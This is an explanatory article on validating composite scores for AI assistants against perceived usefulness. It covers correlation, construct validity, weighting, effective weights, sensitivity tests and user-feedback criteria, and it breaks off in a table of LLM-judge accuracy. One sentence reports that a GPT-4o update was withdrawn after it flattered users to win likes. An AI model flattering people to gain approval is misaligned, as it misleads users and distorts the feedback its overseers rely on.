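# Validating composite scores for AI assistants against perceived usefulness

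## What a composite score is and what it means for one to be valid

A composite score is a single number that combines several measurements. Credit scores and university rankings work this way, as do some of the scores companies use to compare AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. One version of an assistant may be more accurate but slower than another, and a developer who has to choose which to release wants a single figure to decide by. The score is usually a weighted sum, calculated by multiplying each measurement by a weight that reflects how much it should count, then adding the results.

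Take an invented assistant, version A, which its developer scores from 0 to 100 on four components, a component being one of the measurements that go into the composite. Version A gets 80 for helpfulness (the average rating that hired raters give its responses), 70 for accuracy, 90 for safety and 60 for speed. The developer multiplies these by stated weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights add up to 1, so the composite stays on the same scale as its components:

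composite = 0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 78

The developer has four other versions, also invented, and scores them in the same way.

| Version | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Safety | Speed | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 78 |
| B | 60 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 74 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 81 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 85 | 70 | 85 |
| E | 50 | 75 | 80 | 60 | 62 |

Versions with high helpfulness mostly have high composite scores too, and the developer concludes from a correlation of 0.9 between the two that the composite measures usefulness. The correlation is calculated correctly, but whether the conclusion follows depends on what usefulness is and what it takes for a score to measure something.

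### What the 0.9 says

The Pearson correlation, written r, expresses how closely two sets of paired numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). For paired scores x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where Σ means "add up over all the versions". The five helpfulness scores average 70 and the five composites average 76. Version D is 20 points above the first average and 9 above the second, so it adds 20 × 9 = 180 to the top of the fraction. Version E is 20 below and 14 below, which adds 280. Versions A and B add 20 each, and C, whose helpfulness is exactly average, adds nothing. The total is 500. The squared distances from the average come to 1,000 for helpfulness and 310 for the composite, so r = 500 / √310,000, or about 0.90. More than half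 of the 500 comes from version E, which is poor on nearly everything; without it the correlation falls to 0.83.

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how closely the two orderings match. It suits ratings because the step from one star to two may not mean the same as the step from four to five. The versions rank D, A, C, B, E by helpfulness and D, C, A, B, E by the composite. Only A and C change places, and the Spearman correlation is also 0.90.

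Neither correlation coefficient depends on the level of the scores. Adding ten points to every composite would leave both unchanged, so a correlation of 0.9 does not help interpret a score of 78 on its own.

### Usefulness and the things people measure in its place

The standard definition of perceived usefulness comes from research on office software. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) defines it as the degree to which a person believes that using a particular system would improve their performance at work. People also use AI assistants to plan holidays and do homework, so a slightly wider definition fits better: the degree to which users believe the assistant helps them do what they want to do.

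Davis distinguished perceived usefulness from perceived ease of use, the belief that a system takes little effort. Ease of use correlated 0.45 with current usage in one study and 0.59 with future usage in another, but usefulness correlated significantly more strongly with usage in both. The two are probably not independent, since Davis's regressions suggested that ease of use may contribute to usefulness. A program would then seem more useful partly because it takes less effort. Something similar could be true of the speed component in the invented example.

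Three other quantities often stand in for perceived usefulness. Rated helpfulness is a rating of how helpful a response is, which may come from a user, a hired rater or an LLM judge, a language model that a developer uses to score responses. Satisfaction is how pleased users are with the whole experience, including tone and price. Measured benefit is the difference the assistant makes to what people get done, which a researcher could find by timing the same kind of work with and without it.

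Rated quality, perceived usefulness, satisfaction and measured benefit can differ even in a single case where nobody has made a mistake. Suppose an accountant asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula. A hired rater finds the response clear and complete and gives it five out of five. The accountant uses the formula and believes the assistant saves her an hour a week, so perceived usefulness is high. But she dislikes its long preambles and gives it three out of five in a satisfaction survey. Her employer then times her work and finds that she spends the saved hour checking the assistant's output, so the measured benefit is close to zero. The developer of version A has data on rated quality but has made a claim about perceived usefulness.

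### Consistent scores can be wrong

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. If version A scored 78 on one batch of conversations and 66 on another batch of the same kind, a three-point gap between versions A and C would mean very little. An unreliable score cannot correlate strongly with anything except by luck.

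A score can be perfectly repeatable and still not be valid, because it may measure the wrong quality. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a study of how researchers evaluate AI agents, cites an example from a preprint by Gurram. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic grader searched the output for particular strings of text, a method that gives the same verdict every time it is run. Its agreement with each annotator was 0.049, barely better than chance.

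Agreement between several raters doesn't guarantee that a score is valid. Some evaluations use a language model to play the customer, and it can be a poor substitute for a real one. When it is, Caban points out, even judges who agree perfectly are rating distorted conversations.

Researchers often skip even the consistency check. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban picked the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, and five of the 55 involved no ratings, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

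### Construct validity

Nobody can observe a user's belief directly. Psychologists had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out a way to handle it. The paper uses "construct" to mean an attribute that we assume people have and expect their test results to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named after.

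One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples resembles the developer's claim. Suppose that test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible. X might measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more results to the example. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety states have the highest average scores and psychopathic personalities the lowest. X has negligible correlations with social class and vocational aim, which is evidence against the ambition explanation. Together, these results make the anxiety interpretation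 believable. The developer of version A has only one coefficient, like the correlation with sweating, and has not ruled out any other explanation for it.

Evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds:

- Content evidence concerns coverage: do the components take in the whole quality, or only the parts that are easy to score? If users care whether an assistant remembers earlier conversations, the four-component composite misses part of what makes it useful to them.
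- Criterion evidence is a correlation between the score and a criterion, an outside measure that people care about in its own right, such as whether users renew their subscriptions. The criterion may date from the same time as the score or from later, in which case the study tests prediction.
- Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same quality. A composite that measures perceived usefulness should rise and fall with users' answers to a questionnaire about usefulness.
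- Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with measures of different qualities. If the composite correlates as strongly with the length of responses as with the questionnaire, it may be measuring length. Psychologists set convergent and discriminant correlations side by side in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

In the criterion validation procedure that Cronbach and Meehl describe, the investigator obtains an *independent* criterion measure. The developer's 0.9 doesn't meet this condition because the helpfulness ratings make up half of the composite by stated weight, and a sum correlates with its own parts to some extent by arithmetic alone.

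Even an independent criterion may be no better than the score. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The researcher has no obvious reason to trust that judgement over the test. If the test and the ratings agree, the researcher can conclude that they have something in common, but not what it is. The same caution applies to ratings from someone hired to judge AI responses with a minute to spend on each.

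A measure can come to be trusted over the criterion first used to validate it. People first took thermometers seriously because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, physicists developed a theory of heat that explained the readings, and nobody now checks a thermometer by touch. A composite score for assistants could in principle come to be trusted over users' ratings in the same way. It would need to be more consistent than those ratings across many independent observations, and there would need to be some explanation of why it works.

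Cronbach and Meehl thought that the single coefficient of validity developers and reviewers would like would rarely be available, and that researchers could at best hope for bounds. Suppose a test of creativity, defined as something separate from knowledge, correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on laboratory puzzles that call for some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the share that does. The true share then lies between 36 and 84 per cent. This range is wide, and its lower end is uncertain because the test and the puzzles may overlap in something other than creativity.

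### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

Calling a score valid is imprecise, because the same score can support one conclusion but not another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The 2014 edition of the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* likewise says that evidence supports particular interpretations of scores for particular uses, and that the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" is incorrect.

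The composite puts version C ahead of version A, 81 to 78, although the raters found A's responses more helpful. If the composite summarizes the developer's own priorities, C's lead is hard to dispute, because the developer chose the weights and C scores higher under them. If it measures perceived usefulness, C's lead implies that users will find C more useful than A, and they may disagree. If a customer uses it to judge which version will save more working time, the relevant evidence is measured benefit, which neither the raters nor a user survey can provide. A developer with good evidence for one of these readings still needs evidence for the others.

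Such evidence is often missing in published work on language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The review found that only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, even though an argument that the design better captured what users intend could count as evidence. Only 31.2 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which was the closest the review came to recording a test against an outside criterion. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0 per cent.

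In 61.2 per cent of cases in the review, the benchmark's makers defined what they were measuring as a combination of several abilities. They did not necessarily all compute a weighted sum, but their benchmarks raise the same difficulty as composite scores, because one result stands for several things. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately, but allow that a combination can be useful where no single measure is adequate.

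These percentages are somewhat uncertain. In a sample of 46 articles that two reviewers each coded, their agreement beyond chance was moderate, at 0.524. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its figures do not cover in-house composites like the one the developer of version A is defending.

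## Setting the weights and finding what each component contributes

To build a composite score, a developer has to choose the components, put them on one scale, set the weights, and decide whether a strong component can make up for a failing one. People argue most about the weights, since anyone can read them and disagree, but they are easy to misread. In the invented composite for versions A to E, rated helpfulness accounts for about 81 per cent of the differences between the versions' scores, although its stated weight is 50 per cent.

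### Choosing the components

Some composites add up several measurements of a single underlying quality. For example, a questionnaire might ask users in five slightly different ways whether an assistant helps them get things done. Users who believe it does should give high answers to all five, so dropping one question would lose very little information. Psychologists call such a score reflective, because the answers reflect the belief. A formative score defines a quality by adding different things together. The developer's composite is formative, because a fast assistant isn't necessarily safe, and removing the safety component would change what the score measures.

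The distinction matters because people often check composites with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that suits only reflective scores. For k components added together,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the components' variances / variance of their total)

When components rise and fall together, the variance of their total is much larger than the sum of their separate variances, and alpha approaches 1. Unrelated components give an alpha of about 0. Alpha is negative when high scores on one component tend to go with low scores on another.

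*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) presents a formative score that rates organisations from 0 to 100 on how economically they use AI models, which providers bill by the token, a small chunk of text. Two of its three components measure how well an organisation reuses text that the provider has already processed and stored, and the third measures how little of its usage goes to expensive models. The score has an alpha of −0.70. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the components capture different aspects of efficiency, although a questionnaire with the same alpha would be worthless.

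A low alpha is no reason to reject the index, since picking cheap models and reusing stored text both save money, and an organisation can do one without the other. But it isn't evidence for the index either, since three columns of random numbers would have an alpha near zero. Negative correlations between components contribute to the low alpha. Organisations that reuse stored text well tend to rely more on expensive models (the two component scores correlate at −0.41), and averaging the components hides that trade-off.

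For a formative score, the useful checks are whether the components cover the whole quality and whether any of them count the same thing twice. Wong and colleagues left out the average cost per million tokens because it mostly results from choices the other components already measure. By the same reasoning, the developer of the invented composite shouldn't drop safety just because it correlates only 0.28 with helpfulness, since the low correlation means safety adds information the helpfulness ratings lack.

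### Putting them on one scale

Nobody can sensibly add seconds to stars. The developer first makes every component point the same way, so that a faster response earns a higher score, and then rescales it. Min-max scaling sets the worst value to 0 and the best to 1:

scaled x = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Standardising subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average:

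z = (x − average) / standard deviation

The standardised values, or z-scores, all have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that neither z-scores nor min-max scaling is best for everything. Z-scores work badly with very lopsided data, and they make successive editions of a score hard to compare, because the average and standard deviation change. Min-max scaling has a similar problem if the minimum and maximum come from the current data, since one very fast new version would lower every other version's speed score. A developer can avoid this by fixing the end points in advance, for example with 0 for a ten-second wait and 100 for an instant reply.

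Min-max scaling also leaves the components with different amounts of spread. All four components of the invented composite use a 0 to 100 scale, but the versions' helpfulness scores range from 50 to 90 and their safety scores only from 80 to 95.

### Where the weights come from

The most common source of weights is probably expert judgement. Tang and Shang (2025), in *AURA*, describe a chatbot that conducts university surveys and scores the quality of each answer it receives. It scores people rather than assistants, but its designers also had to choose weights. They gave length a weight of 0.20, self-disclosure 0.20, emotion 0.35 and specificity 0.25, and explained their choices. Length and self-disclosure correlated at 0.86, so equal weights would have counted much the same thing twice. Emotion was central to their idea of engagement and varied widely between answers. Specificity was the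 most independent component, but 88.7 per cent of answers scored zero on it. Written reasons like these let a reviewer dispute a particular judgement instead of the whole score, although they are the designers' reasons and users might have different ones.

Developers can instead let users' ratings determine the weights. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed this for spoken dialogue systems, the telephone-based forerunners of today's voice assistants. They treated a system's performance as its success at the task minus the costs of the conversation:

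performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ is the kappa statistic, applied to how often the system and the user exchanged the right information. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns spent repairing misunderstandings, and N converts a value to a z-score. The α here is a weight, not Cronbach's alpha. The evaluator asks users how satisfied they are, then uses linear regression to find the weights that bring the formula's results closest to their answers.

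Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with made-up data from 16 users of two train-timetable systems. Task success received a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and together they accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in satisfaction. The total number of utterances dropped out of the formula, partly because it correlated 0.91 with the number of repairs and so measured nearly the same thing. Its omission therefore doesn't show that users enjoyed long conversations.

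The method's main attraction is that once the weights are known, the formula can predict satisfaction without further surveys. But Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that the weights would carry over to other systems or tasks, and later work supported the warning. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that weights fitted on one system gave much poorer predictions for another, and that weights fitted on novices could not predict the ratings of experienced users.

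The choice of survey also matters. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999), Litman and Pan applied PARADISE to 80 conversations between 20 novices and TOOT, a train-timetable system. Speech recognition accuracy, task success and elapsed time all contributed significantly to satisfaction. But Litman and Pan calculated satisfaction by adding up the answers to eight questions, one of which asked whether the system understood the user. Recognition accuracy was bound to predict that answer to some extent.

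If a developer sets the weights by regression on satisfaction ratings, those ratings can't then serve as an independent test of the score. The regression may also give little weight to qualities users can't see. For example, users may be very satisfied with an assistant that gives confident but wrong answers until they discover the errors.

Dawes made the classic case for simpler weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes used admission test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 psychology graduate students. Regression weights fitted on half the students and tested on the other half gave predictions that correlated 0.38 with the professors' ratings. When Dawes standardised the three predictors and weighted them equally, the correlation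 was 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors' ratings, though that comparison included only 23 of the students.

Regression can do worse than equal weights because it fits chance variation in a small sample along with the real pattern. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before its weights beat equal ones on new data, so the developer's four components would need 60 to 80 observations. With only the five versions as data points, a regression can match any five satisfaction scores exactly, because it has four weights and a constant to adjust. The resulting perfect correlation would be no evidence that the composite predicts satisfaction.

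Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to measure and knowing whether higher or lower values are better, but bad at combining the results in their heads. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the individual features they had recorded did. Dawes also recommended simple weights when nobody can measure the criterion, because regression is then impossible. The evidence supports equal weights for prediction, but a developer may have other reasons for weighting safety heavily.

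### Letting one component make up for another

In a weighted sum, a gain in any component can offset a loss in any other, and the stated weights determine how large the gain must be. The invented composite gives helpfulness a weight of 0.5 and safety 0.2, so a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets a loss of two and a half points in safety. If version D's safety score fell from 85 to 60, its composite would fall only from 85 to 80 and would still be higher than version A's.

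With a weighted geometric mean, a high score on one component offsets less of a low score on another. The developer raises each component to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The United Nations made a similar change for this reason in 2010 to its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. The geometric and ordinary means differ little when a weakness is moderate. With safety at 60, version D would score 79 by the geometric mean and 80 by the ordinary one. If its safety fell to 10, it would score 55 by the geometric mean and 70 by the ordinary one.

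Geometric means also combine badly with min-max scaling, which gives the worst performer on each component a score of zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however narrow the gap to the next-worst performer. When Wong and colleagues tried a geometric version of their index, they replaced zeros with a billionth. An organisation with perfect scores on two components and the worst score on the third would still score 0.001 out of 1 (author's own calculation).

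If a developer will not release an assistant below some level of safety, a separate minimum is clearer than either formula. The developer rejects versions that fall below the minimum and uses the composite to rank the rest. Small differences near the minimum then decide whether a version is rejected, so if the minimum is 80, for example, the safety measurement must be reliable enough to distinguish a 79 from an 81.

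### Stated and effective weights

How much a component separates versions depends on its stated weight, how much its scores vary across versions, and whether those scores rise and fall with the other components. If every version had the same safety score, safety could not affect the ranking even with a weight of 0.9.

The variance of a weighted sum makes this precise:

Var(Σ wᵢxᵢ) = Σ wᵢ²Var(xᵢ) + Σ wᵢwⱼCov(xᵢ, xⱼ), where the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j

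The covariance, Cov, is the correlation between two components multiplied by both their standard deviations. In an invented example, a composite gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and speed a weight of 0.1. Helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2, and speed scores have a standard deviation of 30. The two are uncorrelated, so their covariance is zero.

- Helpfulness contributes (0.9 × 2)² = 3.24.
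- Speed contributes (0.1 × 30)² = 9.
- The total variance is 12.24, of which helpfulness supplies about 26 per cent and speed about 74 per cent.

The developer would tell customers that the score was nine-tenths helpfulness, when it was mostly a ranking by speed.

If both components are standardised and uncorrelated, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make helpfulness supply about 99 per cent of the variance (0.81 / 0.82), not 90 per cent, because the variance formula squares the weights. A 90:10 split of the variance needs weights proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, which are about 0.75 and 0.25 when scaled to sum to 1.

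When components are correlated, each pair shares some variance. The usual definition of an effective weight, which Paruolo and colleagues trace to work by Stanley and Wang in 1968, splits the shared part equally:

effective weight of component i = Cov(wᵢxᵢ, composite) / Var(composite)

The effective weights always add up to 100 per cent. For versions A to E they come out as follows.

| Component | Stated weight | Range of scores | Effective weight |
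|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 50% | 50–90 | 81% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 70–90 | 6% |
| Safety | 20% | 80–95 | 8% |
| Speed | 10% | 60–90 | 6% |

Speed has half the stated weight of accuracy but the same effective weight, because its scores are more spread out and follow the composite more closely. In Tang and Shang's published composite, specificity has a stated weight of 25 per cent, but its effective weight is at most about 12 per cent because so many answers score zero on it (author's own calculation from their published distributions).

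Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure called the main effect, partly because an effective weight can be negative. If helpfulness and speed in the two-component example had a correlation of −0.8, the effective weights would be −30 and 130 per cent, which are hard to interpret as shares. A component's main effect is the average percentage by which the variance of the composite would fall if that component were held constant. When a component has a straight-line relation to the composite, its main effect is the square of the correlation between them. Main effects of correlated components overlap and can add up to more than 100 per cent, so they need rescaling before they can be compared with the stated weights.

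They calculated main effects for six established indices. The table shows two of these indices, with their main effects rescaled to sum to 100 per cent, apart from rounding (author's calculation from the published values).

| Index | Component | Stated weight | Share of main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Academics' opinions | 40% | 36% |
| | Employers' opinions | 10% | 24% |
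| | Staff per student | 20% | 9% |
| | Citations | 20% | 17% |
| | Overseas staff | 5% | 5% |
| | Overseas students | 5% | 7% |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 25% |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 24% |
| | School enrolment | 11% | 25% |
| | Income | 33% | 26% |

The staff-to-student ratio, the university ranking's main indicator of teaching, had less than half the influence its weight suggested. In the Human Development Index, stated weights ranged from 11 to 33 per cent, yet all four components had about equal influence. Countries with long life expectancy mostly have high literacy, enrolment and income as well, so each component ranks them in much the same order. The Sustainable Society Index had the largest mismatch between weights and influence of the six. It gave two components the same weight, but holding one constant would have removed about two-thirds of the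 variance, while holding the other constant would have removed less than a tenth. Some of its components were negatively correlated and partly cancelled each other out.

### Making the effective weights match

Standardising the components equalises their spread but doesn't remove the correlations between them. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who standardises scores for publications, teaching and administrative work and weights them equally. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications are unrelated to both. The main effects are 66 per cent for teaching, 66 per cent for administration and 23 per cent for publications, so faculty who focus on research are at a disadvantage despite the equal weights.

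Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, propose a correction. They multiply the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between the components:

adjusted weights ∝ R⁻¹W

R is the correlation matrix, and W lists how strongly each component should correlate with the composite, relative to the others. If the developer specifies influence as shares of variance, W must contain the square roots of those shares. To give the three components equal influence, the dean would need weights of about 0.46 for publications and 0.27 each for teaching and administration (author's own calculation). Beauducel and Kock tested the method on simulated data with five components, aiming to give two of them four times the influence of the others. Ordinary weighting failed to produce this ratio as the correlations became more uneven, but the adjusted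 weights produced it every time.

Some of the adjusted weights may be negative. Suppose accuracy and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.8, and a developer wants helpfulness to correlate twice as strongly with the composite as accuracy does. The formula then weights helpfulness and accuracy in the ratio 2 to −1. An assistant would lose points by becoming more accurate, which no developer could defend to users. Paruolo and colleagues had already derived an equivalent formula and applied it to five of their six indices. In four of the five, no set of positive weights could give the components their stated importance.

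A mismatch between the stated weights and the components' actual influence is sometimes acceptable. If the developer chose 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety because a point of helpfulness is worth two and a half points of safety, the stated weights are correct. When all the versions are about equally safe, safety should have little influence on which one ranks first, and standardising would make trivial differences in safety count as much as large ones in helpfulness. It is still a mistake to describe those weights as shares of importance. Paruolo and colleagues suggest telling users how much influence each component actually has, and not combining components when there are serious trade-offs between them. If the developer publishes effective weights next to the stated ones, reviewers can see that helpfulness mostly determines the score for these five versions, even though its stated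 share is half.

### Testing whether the ranking depends on the weights

Since reasonable people can disagree about weights, a reviewer should check how changing them affects the ranking. The simplest test is to recalculate the composite with equal weights. Version C then comes first with 86.25, versions B and D tie on 81.25, and A drops to fourth. It also helps to find the weight at which the leader changes. If the other three components keep their relative weights, D beats C as long as helpfulness has a weight above 0.375. A customer who would give helpfulness less weight than that should choose C. The reviewer can then leave out each component in turn to see whether the result depends on a single measurement.

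*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on ten current models. One language model played a user, and another judged whether the assistant showed a particular helpful behaviour or avoided a particular harmful one. The results cover 48,540 conversations, with tests drawn from 26 benchmarks. The main scores count every conversation equally, which gives large benchmarks more influence. Two benchmarks, KORA and a Stanford taxonomy of chatbot harms, supply 183 of the 349 tests of harmful behaviour (author's own count).

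When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues weighted every benchmark equally instead, the models' ranking on helpful behaviour stayed the same. On avoiding harm, GPT-5.6 Terra stayed first, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second. Equal weighting is odd in its own way, because a benchmark with one test of harmful behaviour counts as much as the Stanford taxonomy, which has 109.

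Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also left out one benchmark at a time. Terra led Luna by 0.2 percentage points on helpful behaviour, but removing either KORA or the Stanford taxonomy reversed the order. On avoiding harm, Terra led by 2.1 points and stayed ahead whichever benchmark was removed. They separately resampled the tests to estimate the uncertainty, with a similar result. The 95 per cent interval for Terra's lead ran from −1.3 to 1.7 points on helpful behaviour, which includes zero, and from 0.4 to 3.8 on avoiding harm. They therefore treat the results for individual benchmarks and tests as primary and the overall scores as secondary.

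How much the weights matter depends largely on how the components are correlated. Paruolo and colleagues called the weights "little more than cosmetic" in the 2009 Human Development Index, whose components had an average correlation of 0.74. The weights mattered far more in the Token Efficiency Index. Wong and colleagues compared the ranking under equal weights with the ranking under Benefit of the Doubt, a method that gives each organisation the weights most favourable to it. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.14, and one organisation went from 34th place out of 39 to second.

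## Choosing a measure of usefulness to test the score against

So far the developer has compared the composite for versions A to E with only the helpfulness ratings, which supply half of its stated weight. A real test needs a criterion from outside the composite, and there are at least seven candidates.

| Criterion | What it captures | What it misses | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired raters' scores | Whether a response looks correct and complete to a careful reader | Whether it solved the user's problem | The people who asked the questions |
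| Pairwise votes | Which of two responses people prefer | How good either response is | People who don't take part in comparisons |
| Survey scales | Users' belief that the assistant helps them | Which responses led to that belief | People who gave up or never started |
| Like and dislike buttons | An immediate reaction in real use | Errors the user hasn't noticed | Nearly everyone, because few people click |
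| Behaviour, such as rephrasing or leaving | Reactions from users who never click | The reason for the behaviour | People who quietly put up with bad answers |
| Task success | Whether people got the right result | Enjoyment, and tasks with no right answer | People whose work is hard to score |
| Long-term retention | Whether users keep coming back | Price, habit and employers' choices | Users of a new version |

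### Hired raters

Hired raters are convenient because they can score any response a developer gives them, but they didn't ask the question, so they have to guess what the user thought of the answer. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well raters can do this, using conversations with a Chinese AI assistant that had drawn positive or negative feedback from users. Three people with more than three years' experience in customer-service call centres each guessed which kind of feedback 50 conversations had received, half of them positive. They were right 68, 74 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

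With so few conversations, each figure could be off by about 13 points (author's own calculation). Even so, a composite that matched these raters' judgments exactly would have been wrong about roughly a third of the conversations.

### Votes between two assistants

In a pairwise vote, a user sends the same messages to two anonymous assistants and picks the better one. The best-known votes come from LMArena, a public website whose voters are whoever happens to visit.

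Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited a more balanced group of 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for a project called HUMAINE. They recruited through their employer, Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research, and balanced the sample across 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants chose their own topic, sent at least three messages, and then compared two assistants on four qualities and overall. The study covered 28 models.

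The ranking depended on who voted. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found substantial differences between groups of voters on LMArena. A composite could therefore agree well with younger people's votes but poorly with older people's.

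A model's rank also depended on the question. xAI's Grok 3 came second on task performance and eighth on communication style. Petrova and colleagues treat task performance as their counterpart to Davis's perceived usefulness, so those votes suit the developer's claim better than the overall ones. But ties were more common on task performance, ranging from 32 per cent of votes in the youngest group to 39 per cent in the oldest, compared with 10 per cent of overall votes. On trust, ethics and safety, the tie rate was 65 per cent. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to judge safety.

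Ties push the models' scores closer together. HUMAINE turns votes into scores with a formula in which η is assistant A's advantage over assistant B and ν sets how common ties are:

chance that A wins = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

chance of a tie = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

A win earns one point and a tie half a point, so equally good assistants average 0.5. If equally good assistants tie 10 per cent of the time, an assistant with an advantage of 0.5 averages 0.71 points per comparison. If they tie 65 per cent of the time, an assistant with the same advantage averages only 0.59 (author's own calculation).

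A vote also doesn't show whether the winner was useful, since both assistants might have been poor. HUMAINE participants typically finished in about 15 minutes, before most could have tried any advice they received. Outside experiments, people usually see one response at a time.

### Clicks and behaviour in real use

UXBench starts from feedback that users gave during ordinary use. According to the project's web page, *UXBench* (2026), the feedback comes from 71,584 conversations with Tencent's assistant Yuanbao that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. All the users had agreed to let researchers use their conversations. Hong and colleagues also counted how often six signs of dissatisfaction appeared in a separate sample of 40,000 sessions.

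| Signal | What the user did | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Sent much the same message again | 10,337 |
| Rephrase | Asked for the same thing in other words | 4,773 |
| Skim | Replied too soon to have read the response | 756 |
| Complain | Said the response was bad | 199 |
| Dismiss | Brushed the response aside | 187 |
| Dislike | Pressed the dislike button | 65 |

That is about one dislike in every 615 sessions. To collect 1,000 dislikes for each of versions A to E, the developer would need about three million sessions (author's own calculation). People who click may also differ from those who don't. A like records what pleased someone at that moment, which can include flattery, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

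Behavioural data are far more plentiful but harder to interpret. Someone who repeats a request for a poem may want another poem. The rule for skimming flags a user's reply that comes within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the assistant's response. For responses longer than 200 characters, only the 30-second limit matters (author's own calculation, assuming the rule counts characters). The rule would therefore flag a user who found the answer in the first line of a long response and replied within 30 seconds. Hong and colleagues had a language model check the matches, which should remove some of these mistakes.

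Leaving a conversation is ambiguous too, because people also leave when they have what they came for. Its meaning is clearer after a complaint. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83 per cent of conversations ended immediately after the assistant replied badly to the complaint.

Hong and colleagues also looked at why users were unhappy. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the main fault in 1,000 responses with negative feedback, and people checked the resulting categories. Wordiness or repetition was the most common fault, at 34 per cent, followed by incomplete work at 25 per cent. Factual errors accounted for 11 per cent, though users can't object to errors they don't notice. The composite for versions A to E has no component for wordiness.

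### Predicting what users would say

Because real feedback is scarce, a developer may want an LLM judge to predict it. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 2,000 conversations, half with positive feedback and half with negative, and asked the models whether each user had been satisfied. The table shows three of these models and a specialised one that the researchers trained.

| Judge | All correct | Satisfied users recognised | Dissatisfied users recognised |
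|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Specially trained model | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

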